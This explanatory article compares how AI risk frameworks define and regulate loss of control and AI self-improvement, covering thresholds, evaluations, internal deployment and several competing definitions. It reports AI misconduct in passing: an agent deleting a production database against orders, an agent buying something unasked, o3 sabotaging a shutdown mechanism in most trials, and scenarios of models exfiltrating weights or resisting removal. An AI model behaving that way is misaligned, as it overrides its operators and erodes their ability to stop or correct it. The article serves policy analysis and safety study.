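# Loss of control and autonomous self-improvement as hazards in AI risk frameworks

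## What AI risk frameworks are and how they handle a danger

An AI risk framework is a published set of rules for assessing and reducing the severe risks of advanced AI models. It may be a company's own policy, a voluntary code or a statute. Since 2023, AI companies, the European Union, several US states and bodies in China have written such frameworks. Much of their content concerns people who might use AI to build biological weapons or break into computer systems. Many also cover two hazards that do not depend on a malicious user. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The other is self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better ones.

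The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, from drafting contracts to explaining chemistry papers, and which other companies can build into many products. EU regulators use computing power as a rough stand-in for a model's capability. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Above 10^25, a hundred times as much, the EU presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", and its developer takes on safety and security duties. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would bear those duties. They also warned, in the opening statement of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 mark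 within a few years.

These models get their own rules in large part because they are general-purpose. An engineer who designs a brake knows what it is for, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model learns much of what it can do by testing it after training. Every product that contains a model also inherits its faults. OpenAI gave a similar reason in December 2023, when it opened its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* by admitting that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had "fallen far short of where we need to be". It defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Governments have a further reason to step in because a company deciding how much risk to accept also has a product to sell.

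### Kinds of framework and their legal force

Companies wrote the first frameworks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, and each framework includes provisions for updating it, so details go out of date quickly.

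International pledges followed in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework before a further summit in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep it below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty. Four more companies joined later. Six of the original sixteen (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) do not appear on METR's list of December 2025, well after the deadline.

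In the European Union, the AI Act is binding law. Its Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical details that the Act leaves open. A company may sign this EU Code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

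CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code obeys the law. Under the Code's own text, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory can show compliance more easily but the regulator can still disagree. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for models already on the market. From then on, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He doubts that this will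 deter companies whose spending already far exceeds their revenue.

Statutes can also make a company's own framework legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer still chooses much of the content, but it is legally required to keep the promises it publishes.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

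Suppose a model can copy its own weights, the numbers it acquired in training, to a computer outside the company. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The model's skill is only one of the things that determine whether a copy ever gets out.

*Capability* is what the model can do, which in this case means finding the files, getting past the access controls and setting up a working copy elsewhere. *Propensity* is what the model tends to do, here whether it tries when it has the chance. *Affordance* is what its setting lets it do, which depends on whether the machine has a network connection and whether the model's account has permission to read the weights.

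If the skill, the tendency or the network access is missing, the weights probably stay where they are. A model without the skill would fail if it tried to take them. A model with the skill and the access but not the tendency would leave the files alone unless a person told it to take them. A model with the skill and the tendency but no network access couldn't send the files out, although a sufficiently capable one might find a connection that its developers overlooked. This possibility makes affordances harder to determine than they seem, because developers can list only the routes they know about.

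A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as the model in the same example that can copy itself. The harm is the damage done, for instance if an escaped copy disables a hospital's computers. Risk, as the AI Act uses the word, combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The Code has no entry for "hazard", and its nearest term is "systemic risk source", which covers any factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or together with others.

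According to Papadatos in AI Frontiers, companies typically compare test results with a capability threshold and do not estimate how probable or severe the harm would be. The Code requires such an estimate, but it does not have to be a number. Samwald and colleagues accept a qualitative score, such as "moderate".

Frameworks also distinguish misuse by people from danger that comes from a model's own conduct. In misuse, a person intends harm and uses the model to help, for example by asking for help with a nerve agent. A model may also act harmfully without anyone asking it to. One possible cause is misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what people intend or value. Google DeepMind's framework has separate sets of thresholds for misuse, misalignment and machine-learning research, while xAI's separates malicious use from loss of control.

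The division between misuse and a model's own conduct affects what a test can establish. For misuse, measuring capability tells a developer much of what they need to know, because they can safely assume that someone has the bad intention. For a model's own conduct, propensity matters just as much. There is still a case for measuring capability first, since a model that cannot copy itself will not do so whatever its tendencies. But if the model can copy itself, a developer who has measured only capability does not know whether to expect an attempt.

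### The routine that most frameworks share

In most AI risk frameworks, the developer names a danger, sets a threshold, tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether to proceed, though the wording varies. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company has since replaced, is a convenient example because it is short and explicitly mentions self-copying.

OpenAI chose four categories of danger to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy". It placed self-copying under autonomy, which it described as a prerequisite for a model to exfiltrate its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources. The company also promised to keep looking for dangers it had not thought of.

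**Setting a threshold.** A threshold is the level of capability or risk that a framework sets for requiring further safeguards or a halt. OpenAI graded each category as low, medium, high or critical. A model reached the critical level of autonomy if it could move its own weights out "under current prevailing security", survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, or do AI research with no human help. The first condition depends on the company's security as well as on the model, so better security could lower a model's grade even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were speculative. The EU Code calls thresholds "systemic risk tiers" and requires that they be measurable. Signatories must define the tiers by capability and may also include propensity.

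**Testing the model.** A model evaluation tests a model's capabilities, propensities or safeguards. It may be a set of exam questions, a practical task in a simulated computer network, or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the same model might succeed with better instructions or tools. Developers therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI planned to test versions that it had tuned for the dangerous task, and to run the same tests with and without safeguards. In seven of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared, the developer commits to full elicitation.

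**Adding safeguards.** A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers a risk. A developer might guard against self-copying by training the model not to attempt it, monitoring what it does, restricting which accounts can read the weights, or running the model in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment with little or no access to anything outside. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve frameworks and protection of the weights in eleven, but it defines both measures by their use against unauthorised people, so these counts are weak evidence of safeguards against a model that acts on its own. The EU Code goes further by including a model that removes its own weights in its definition of insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and spies.

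**Deciding whether to proceed.** Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the company could release a model only if its grade with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. A model that could still copy its own weights out of the company's systems would have stayed at critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop work on it until better safeguards lowered the grade. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Under the EU Code, a developer that finds the risks unacceptable keeps adding safeguards and reassessing the model until they are acceptable, and only then goes ahead.

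The routine does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the EU Code, the developer sets that level but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to change when a release date is near. CSET reported in July 2025 that almost no leading company had defined acceptable levels of risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, but a threshold can set when extra safeguards begin without limiting how much risk may remain once they are in place. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but accepts that nobody can yet write a comparable figure for every AI risk.

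### Models in use inside the company

Developers often use a model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, before they release it to the public. This is called internal deployment. It matters for both hazards because a model that helps build its successor works on the developer's own machines, possibly with access to the weights and the tools for changing them. Rules that apply only from public release would not cover that work.

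OpenAI's 2023 framework defined deployment as release for external impact, so use by OpenAI's own staff did not count, though the limits on further development still applied. Whether the EU Code covers internal deployment is a matter of interpretation. Papadatos argues that it excludes models used only for a company's own AI research, because the AI Act regulates only models on the EU market, and he calls this a crucial gap for loss of control. But the Code's wording is broader, since signatories may proceed with the "use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the definition of use includes use by the signatory itself. Both readings can be right if the Code covers internal work on models that a company sells or plans to sell, but not models it never intends to put on the market. Such models may be few, but they would include a company's strongest research model if the company kept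 it to itself.

Eight of the twelve company frameworks in METR's comparison name loss of control, self-improvement or a closely related hazard, while those of Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA name neither. Frameworks also classify the hazards differently. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI self-improvement as a separate category, whereas the EU Code lists loss of control as the risk and self-improvement as a possible cause. A comparison therefore has to cover what each framework means by loss of control and self-improvement, and what it requires developers to do about them.

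## What "loss of control" means

Developers already have legal duties that refer to loss of control, but the term has no agreed definition. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, looked for a common definition in AI research and in older industries but found none in either (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025). The phrase can refer to a skid in car safety, and to a runaway chain reaction or lost radioactive material in the nuclear industry.

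The definition determines which events count as loss of control. A coding agent ignoring an instruction would qualify under a broad definition, which means loss of control has already happened. If the term covers only situations from which nobody can recover, incident reports will be of little use, because even the first would describe something that can no longer be reversed.

### Three definitions

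The EU Code's definition has the most legal weight of the three. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote it in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The definition covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible sources: misalignment, self-reasoning (a model's understanding of its own situation), self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. These are all properties of a model or things a model does, but the Code describes them only as sources from which the risks "may emerge". That leaves room for others, such as a company coming to rely too heavily on a model.

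The word "or" leaves it unclear whether people must lose all three abilities or only one. Stix and colleagues give two recent examples of what would count as loss of control if losing one were enough. A coding agent deleted a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, bought something when the user asked it only to find the cheapest option. Neither user could reliably direct the model, though presumably both could have switched it off.

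Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread at scale. The argument is good because it relies on the Code's own text. It also means that harm is part of the Code's test, even though the definition mentions only abilities.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter definition. Its 2025 edition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, described AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes at least one system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control can be expensive or even impossible, according to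 a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That wording would include a case that people could end only at enormous cost. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reads the 2026 edition more narrowly, citing it as an example of using the term for permanent loss of control.

The 2026 edition places loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, alongside fabricated information and faulty code. The law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains that loss of control may occur if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. No current product comes close to meeting this definition, but Stix and colleagues think some might meet a literal reading of the EU's definition.

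The third definition comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far outside its "authorized constraints" that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". A later version in the same paper also requires that the operator be unable to return the system itself to an earlier safe state. The two versions can classify the same incident differently. If an agent emails patient records to strangers, and the hospital can restore the agent from a backup but cannot get the records back, the incident could meet the first version but not the second.

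Of the three definitions, only IST's requires a particular cause, so it excludes a system that does great damage while staying within the permissions people gave it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also treat everything seen so far as a warning sign rather than actual loss of control, and they propose a scale from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (emergency) for tracking such signs. In one experiment they describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. They classify this as self-preserving behaviour, one of seven indicators that a system may be moving towards loss of control. The researchers ran the trials in a sandbox and could presumably still have stopped the model by other means.

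### Where the definitions part

Most authors treat loss of control as a hazard, a condition in which harm becomes possible. Others include the harm in the definition. A RAND report that Stix and colleagues quote defines loss of control as a failure of oversight "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Barrett and colleagues mention a third view, from a researcher named Gomez, that losing control of an AI is itself a psychological harm. The hazard view is useful in a framework because a developer can act before anyone gets hurt, but it also counts small lapses in control unless another rule excludes them, as the EU's notion of systemic risk does.

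The definitions also differ on whose loss of control counts. IST refers to "the human operator", the EU Code to "humans", and the *International AI Safety Report* to "anyone". If an agent locks a company out of its own servers but the police can still shut it down, the operator has lost control but society as a whole hasn't. Carlucci and colleagues separate these two levels explicitly, noting that a loss that looks like stolen intellectual property to a developer may be uncontrolled proliferation to everyone else.

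Definitions vary widely in how recoverable a loss of control can be. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. The *Gladstone Action Plan* (2024), which Stix and colleagues also quote, reserves the term for an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The database deletion would meet the bill's definition but fall far short of the plan's.

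The last difference concerns causes. Bengio distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make a similar distinction between losing control *of* AI and losing control *to* AI. They compare losing control to AI with the history of the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to a party that came to maintain the system mainly for its own sake. Their formal definition covers only losing control of AI, because people who willingly hand over decisions have authorised the system to make them. Developers can look for active loss of control by testing a model, but tests before release can't measure how customers will use it, which largely determines whether passive loss of control occurs.

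### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement by grading outcomes. They searched 130 works for passages that explained how an AI system could bring about a particular result. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 of them were concrete enough for the team to estimate an economic cost.

They grade each scenario on two measures. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting whatever it has already set in motion. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

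The result is three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Stix and colleagues do not count it as loss of control.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, which severely slows work at hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. This counts as loss of control under the 2025 wording of the *International AI Safety Report* while it lasts, because nobody has a clear path to regaining control, but it would not count under a definition that requires permanence.

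Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. To plot the scenarios, they convert each cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

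An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion, the paper's figure for extinction, scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold falls at about 62. The scale is logarithmic because costs in the scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and on a linear scale everything except extinction would be bunched near 0.

Persistence is hard to put a cost on, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both measures. This makes a scenario's two scores always equal, so the graph in effect has only one dimension. It can't show an event that is mild but very hard to stop, such as a harmless program that copies itself for years, or one that is devastating but over in minutes. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy and invite others to find better ones.

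The position of the line is also somewhat arbitrary. The least costly of the 12 scenarios has a cost about twenty times the line, so a line at $5 billion would have sorted them the same way. The same government assessment used a lower figure, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that caused $500 million of damage to a power grid would be a national-level event by that standard, but a deviation on Apollo's scale.

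Stix and colleagues also infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small events, because they found no scenarios involving little damage. This is weak evidence, since people who write scenarios about advanced AI are mostly worried about catastrophes and have little reason to describe a deleted database. The distinction between deviation and the more severe categories is still useful, because regulators can use it to name minor failures, which may be early signs of something worse, without treating each one as an emergency.

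### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues use the term *state of vulnerability* for a situation in which an advanced AI system has, or could acquire on its own, enough capability, resources and access to cause bounded or strict loss of control as soon as something triggers it. People might create this situation by giving a capable system wide permissions in, say, a military network. An AI system might also create it by exploiting security flaws to gain unauthorized access.

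The trigger for loss of control would be a malfunction, which can be divided into misalignment and "pure malfunction", an error with no misaligned goal behind it. In one harmless example of a pure malfunction, some early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp".

From here they argue that disaster is likely in the long run. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI systems more access, so society will probably reach a state of vulnerability. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could guarantee that a system would never malfunction during its service life, so they conclude that every deployment carries some risk of disaster.

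This argument is weaker if the danger declines over time. If the chance of a trigger were 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if better safeguards halved the chance each year, starting from 1%, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, and they rely partly on the precautionary principle, under which people assume the worse case when they can't rule it out. They also define a state of vulnerability as one in which a trigger is enough to cause loss of control. An odd answer about the word "distribute" would be enough only in a very badly arranged system. So the argument depends mainly on its first step, the claim that people will build systems in which one error could do so much harm.

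They think people could hold such a state in suspension indefinitely, with strict monitoring, emergency plans and limits on what the system can affect. Control would not have been lost, but keeping it would depend on safeguards that must still work every time someone changes the system or its permissions.

### What control is in the first place

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues object that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. The objection applies well to the phrase "outside of anyone's control", which uses the word that needs explaining. It is less fair to the EU Code, which at least names three abilities. But Chin and colleagues think such definitions focus on the wrong thing, because people want to control AI for the sake of things like food, friendship and good services, and it is often unclear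 how losing control of an AI system would lead to losing those.

They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. The condition about foregone conclusions is needed because otherwise anyone who wanted the sun to rise would be in control of it. Control in this sense has four parts. Take a city that wants clean drinking water:

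- The city must be able to set the goal, and to change it if, for example, doctors discover a new pollutant.
- It needs a working control loop, which means measuring the water, deciding what to do and then doing it.
- It needs what engineers call requisite variety, enough capacity to cope with disturbances such as a flood.
- Its departments must have goals that fit together, so that the one saving money doesn't switch off the filters.

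If any of these fails, the city has lost some control over its water. An AI system that fed false readings to the sensors could cause such a failure without gaining control of anything itself. Control in this sense also depends on whose goals we consider and at what level. The engineers at one pumping station might lose control of their pumps for a day while the city still supplies clean water.

This definition is too broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has long existed and does not require superintelligence. But droughts, strikes and bank failures also stop people from achieving their goals. Suppose a supermarket uses AI to set its prices and drives a small grocer out of business. The grocer has lost control in this sense, although the AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A regulator could hardly order a developer to stop work whenever someone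 fails to achieve a goal.

Another difficulty arises when AI changes what people want. People who gradually came to want only what AI systems offered them would still be setting goals and achieving them. Chin and colleagues list replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control, but this requires someone to decide which goals are productive.

Chin and colleagues' definition is better suited to explaining how an AI system could lead to harm than to setting a threshold at which a developer must halt. They do not propose it as such a threshold, and they say they don't want to replace other approaches. To use it in a framework, a regulator would have to add a limit on severity, such as Apollo's, and specify whose goals count.

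### What safety engineering adds

Safety engineers have studied loss of control for decades in fields such as aviation and chemical processing. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control rather than just a broken part. The engineer first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The engineer then models who controls what, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could come about. A system is under control as long as it stays within its *safety constraints*, the limits that keep it out of hazardous states.

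When a company lets an AI agent edit its code, the staff are the controller and the agent's work is the controlled process. Staff act on the agent through permissions and a stop command, and they rely on logs to understand what it is doing. They can lose control if the stop command fails, if the logs arrive late, or if they misunderstand them. Barrett and colleagues adapt STPA to AI by collecting prompts that help an analyst ask how AI in particular might make each part of this loop fail.

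Control can fail even when every component works as its designers intended. If a monitor reports every thirty minutes and an agent can do serious damage in five, the staff can't stop the agent in time. For AI that a developer uses internally, Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes it makes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Including the time limit improves on the EU Code's wording, since being able to shut down a model is of little use if the shutdown comes too late.

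Carlucci and colleagues then applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI developer, assembled from published company frameworks, other public documents and law. They found about 50 points on which the published rules were incomplete or inconsistent. They found no named person or body responsible for several tasks, including deciding to pause or restrict a deployment. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could scale it back. As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider can't check. The researchers also warn that day-to-day variation can gradually weaken safeguards without any single failure.

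They chose methods that do not require probabilities because they think nobody can yet estimate them for loss of control. There has been no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models tend to do are still too immature to provide one. This supports the EU Code's decision to accept qualitative risk estimates, at least for this hazard.

STPA leaves the analyst to decide how much harm matters by choosing the losses and constraints, so two analysts can reach different conclusions about the same system. Barrett and colleagues limit their study to fairly simple arrangements. They leave out systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves and systems with no single controller, which are some of the cases that worry people most.

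### Five test cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases: an agent gets out of its sandbox and staff stop it within hours; thieves steal a model's weights; a hospital depends on a model so heavily that switching it off would endanger patients; someone deliberately releases an autonomous agent that nobody can recall; and people gradually hand over more decisions to AI. Some of the verdicts are debatable, because the definitions were not written with these cases in mind.

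| Definition | Agent leaves sandbox | Stolen weights | Hospital model | Deliberate release | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable | Yes, if the harm is wide enough | Probably not |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if nobody can reverse it |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No, but a warning sign | No | No | Only if the agent exceeds its orders | No |
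| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | No, without a malfunction | Perhaps a state of vulnerability | Yes by outcome, no by cause | Outside their scope |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, briefly | Yes, for the developer | Partly | Yes, for the people it harms | Yes, by degrees |
| Barrett and colleagues (STPA) | Yes, until staff stop it | Yes, as a security failure | Not yet | Depends on the system studied | Outside their scope |

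Whether the escaped agent counts as a loss of control depends heavily on duration and harm. Staff could not direct it for a few hours but could still shut it down, so the EU classification depends on how the ambiguous "or" is read and on how much damage the agent did. Stix and colleagues would class the escape as a deviation as long as the damage stayed below $1.4 billion. An STPA analyst would say that the company lost control as soon as the agent left the sandbox. Carlucci and colleagues' version is stricter about harm. It depends on whether staff stopped the agent in time, and they would have been too late if it had already wiped a customer's records.

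If someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot modify or shut down the stolen copy, but the thieves can. It is therefore hard to say that humans have lost control of the model. The theft may be extremely dangerous, but mainly because the thieves could misuse the model. Frameworks usually address theft through security rules, and a definition of loss of control that included it would combine two problems with different solutions. The theft could still lead to loss of control if the thieves ran the model carelessly and it stopped obeying them.

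The hospital model is harder to classify because nothing has gone wrong. It follows instructions and has an off switch, but nobody dares to use it. Under the EU Code, the hospital still has control if "ability" means technical ability, but not if it means what staff could do in practice. Even on the second reading, one hospital would hardly affect the whole Union market. Chin and colleagues' definition fits best, because the hospital can still achieve its main goal of treating patients but can no longer choose to do so without the model. Even before an accident, an STPA analyst would record a missing control action and recommend a fallback, such as paper records and regular practice in working without the model.

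Two of the definitions are unclear about whether deliberately releasing an agent counts as loss of control. Under IST's definition, an agent that does what its operator wants stays within its authorised constraints and produces intended results. Yet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves quote a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which lists deliberate release as one way of losing control. Stix and colleagues grade scenarios by outcome, so an agent that caused enough damage and was hard enough to stop would count. But they also require a malfunction, and an agent that carries out a malicious order is not malfunctioning. The EU Code and the *International AI Safety Report* handle this case better because under both, loss of control depends on whether people can still control the agent, regardless of who released it.

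In the gradual handover, each AI system may remain easy to stop. A bank could switch off its lending model and a ministry its planning model, but after twenty years both might have too few staff who know how to do the work. Stix and colleagues leave this kind of disempowerment out because its outcome is too uncertain to quantify, although they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" with no identifiable moment when it happened. The EU definition refers to "a model", which makes it hard to apply to a change that involves thousands of models and the institutions that use them. The handover could continue even if every developer involved kept its own models fully controllable and had no loss of control to report.

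## What self-improvement means and why it is treated as a hazard

People are gradually handing AI research over to AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. AI companies now call this idea recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI, as quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, already sees "early signs" of it in today's systems. Both companies may be right, because people use "self-improvement" to mean at least five different things.

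### Five things that go by one name

A system can change its own code or set-up while it runs. A model usually works inside a program called a scaffold, which supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The model can rewrite the scaffold without changing its own weights. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code. The system keeps agents according to their scores on programming tests, and some parts of the search never change. Its name refers to an older proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese technology blogger's account of the field, explains that such proofs are almost impossible in practice, so engineers now let the system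 try a change and test the result.

Self-replication means that a model runs copies of itself without authorisation, for instance by renting a server and loading its weights there. A copy is no more capable than the original, so replication improves nothing unless the copies then do research. It matters mainly because people can't easily switch off copies they don't know about. Developers look for the ability in staged tests, but it is much less clear whether a model could keep copies running for long in the outside world.

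AI also now routinely assists human researchers. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked the company's model, Claude, to investigate. Claude traced the problem to one obscure setting in about two hours, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

AI R&D automation means that AI systems do AI research and engineering, with or without human direction. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules,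 and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. AI systems have therefore automated some well-defined projects, but not the development of a leading model from start to finish.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system builds a more capable successor with little or no human work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through many agents, automated tests and data centres, not only through one program rewriting itself. Under the criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a more capable successor counts only if it can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and if such gains continue in later generations.

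Nobody has publicly shown an AI system that keeps getting better at improving itself. AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco, ran unattended for eight days and kept seven successive improvements to an agent's code. But according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview on a Chinese technology news site, no evidence shows that the improved agent was better at making further improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, found that some systems improve how they produce updates in limited settings, but that studies have not established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

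Every large developer today would meet a framework's threshold if it were set at AI assistance, and no developer would meet it if it were set at recursive self-improvement. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much automation between those two levels should count.

### The argument in five steps

The case for treating self-improvement as a hazard runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does a growing share of AI research.
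2. This speeds up AI progress.
3. Faster progress outruns testing and safeguards.
4. Flaws in one model can pass to the next, or corrupt the safety work that should find them.
5. Developers therefore need a threshold for this capability before any harm appears.

Either problem alone would be a reason for concern. Flaws passing from model to model would matter even at today's pace of development, and so would testing falling behind, even if models inherited nothing from earlier ones.

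### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detailed figures, both about their own work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August coding agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

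These figures mostly measure activity. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* fairly objects that the 3.1 agent-days figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and only a minimal share of the agents' output was high-level planning. On OpenAI's index of self-improvement ability, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The company has not published the full tasks or their weights, so, as 虎嗅网 warns, the score does not show that the model is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

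Kirgis and colleagues tested what the agents still lack. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

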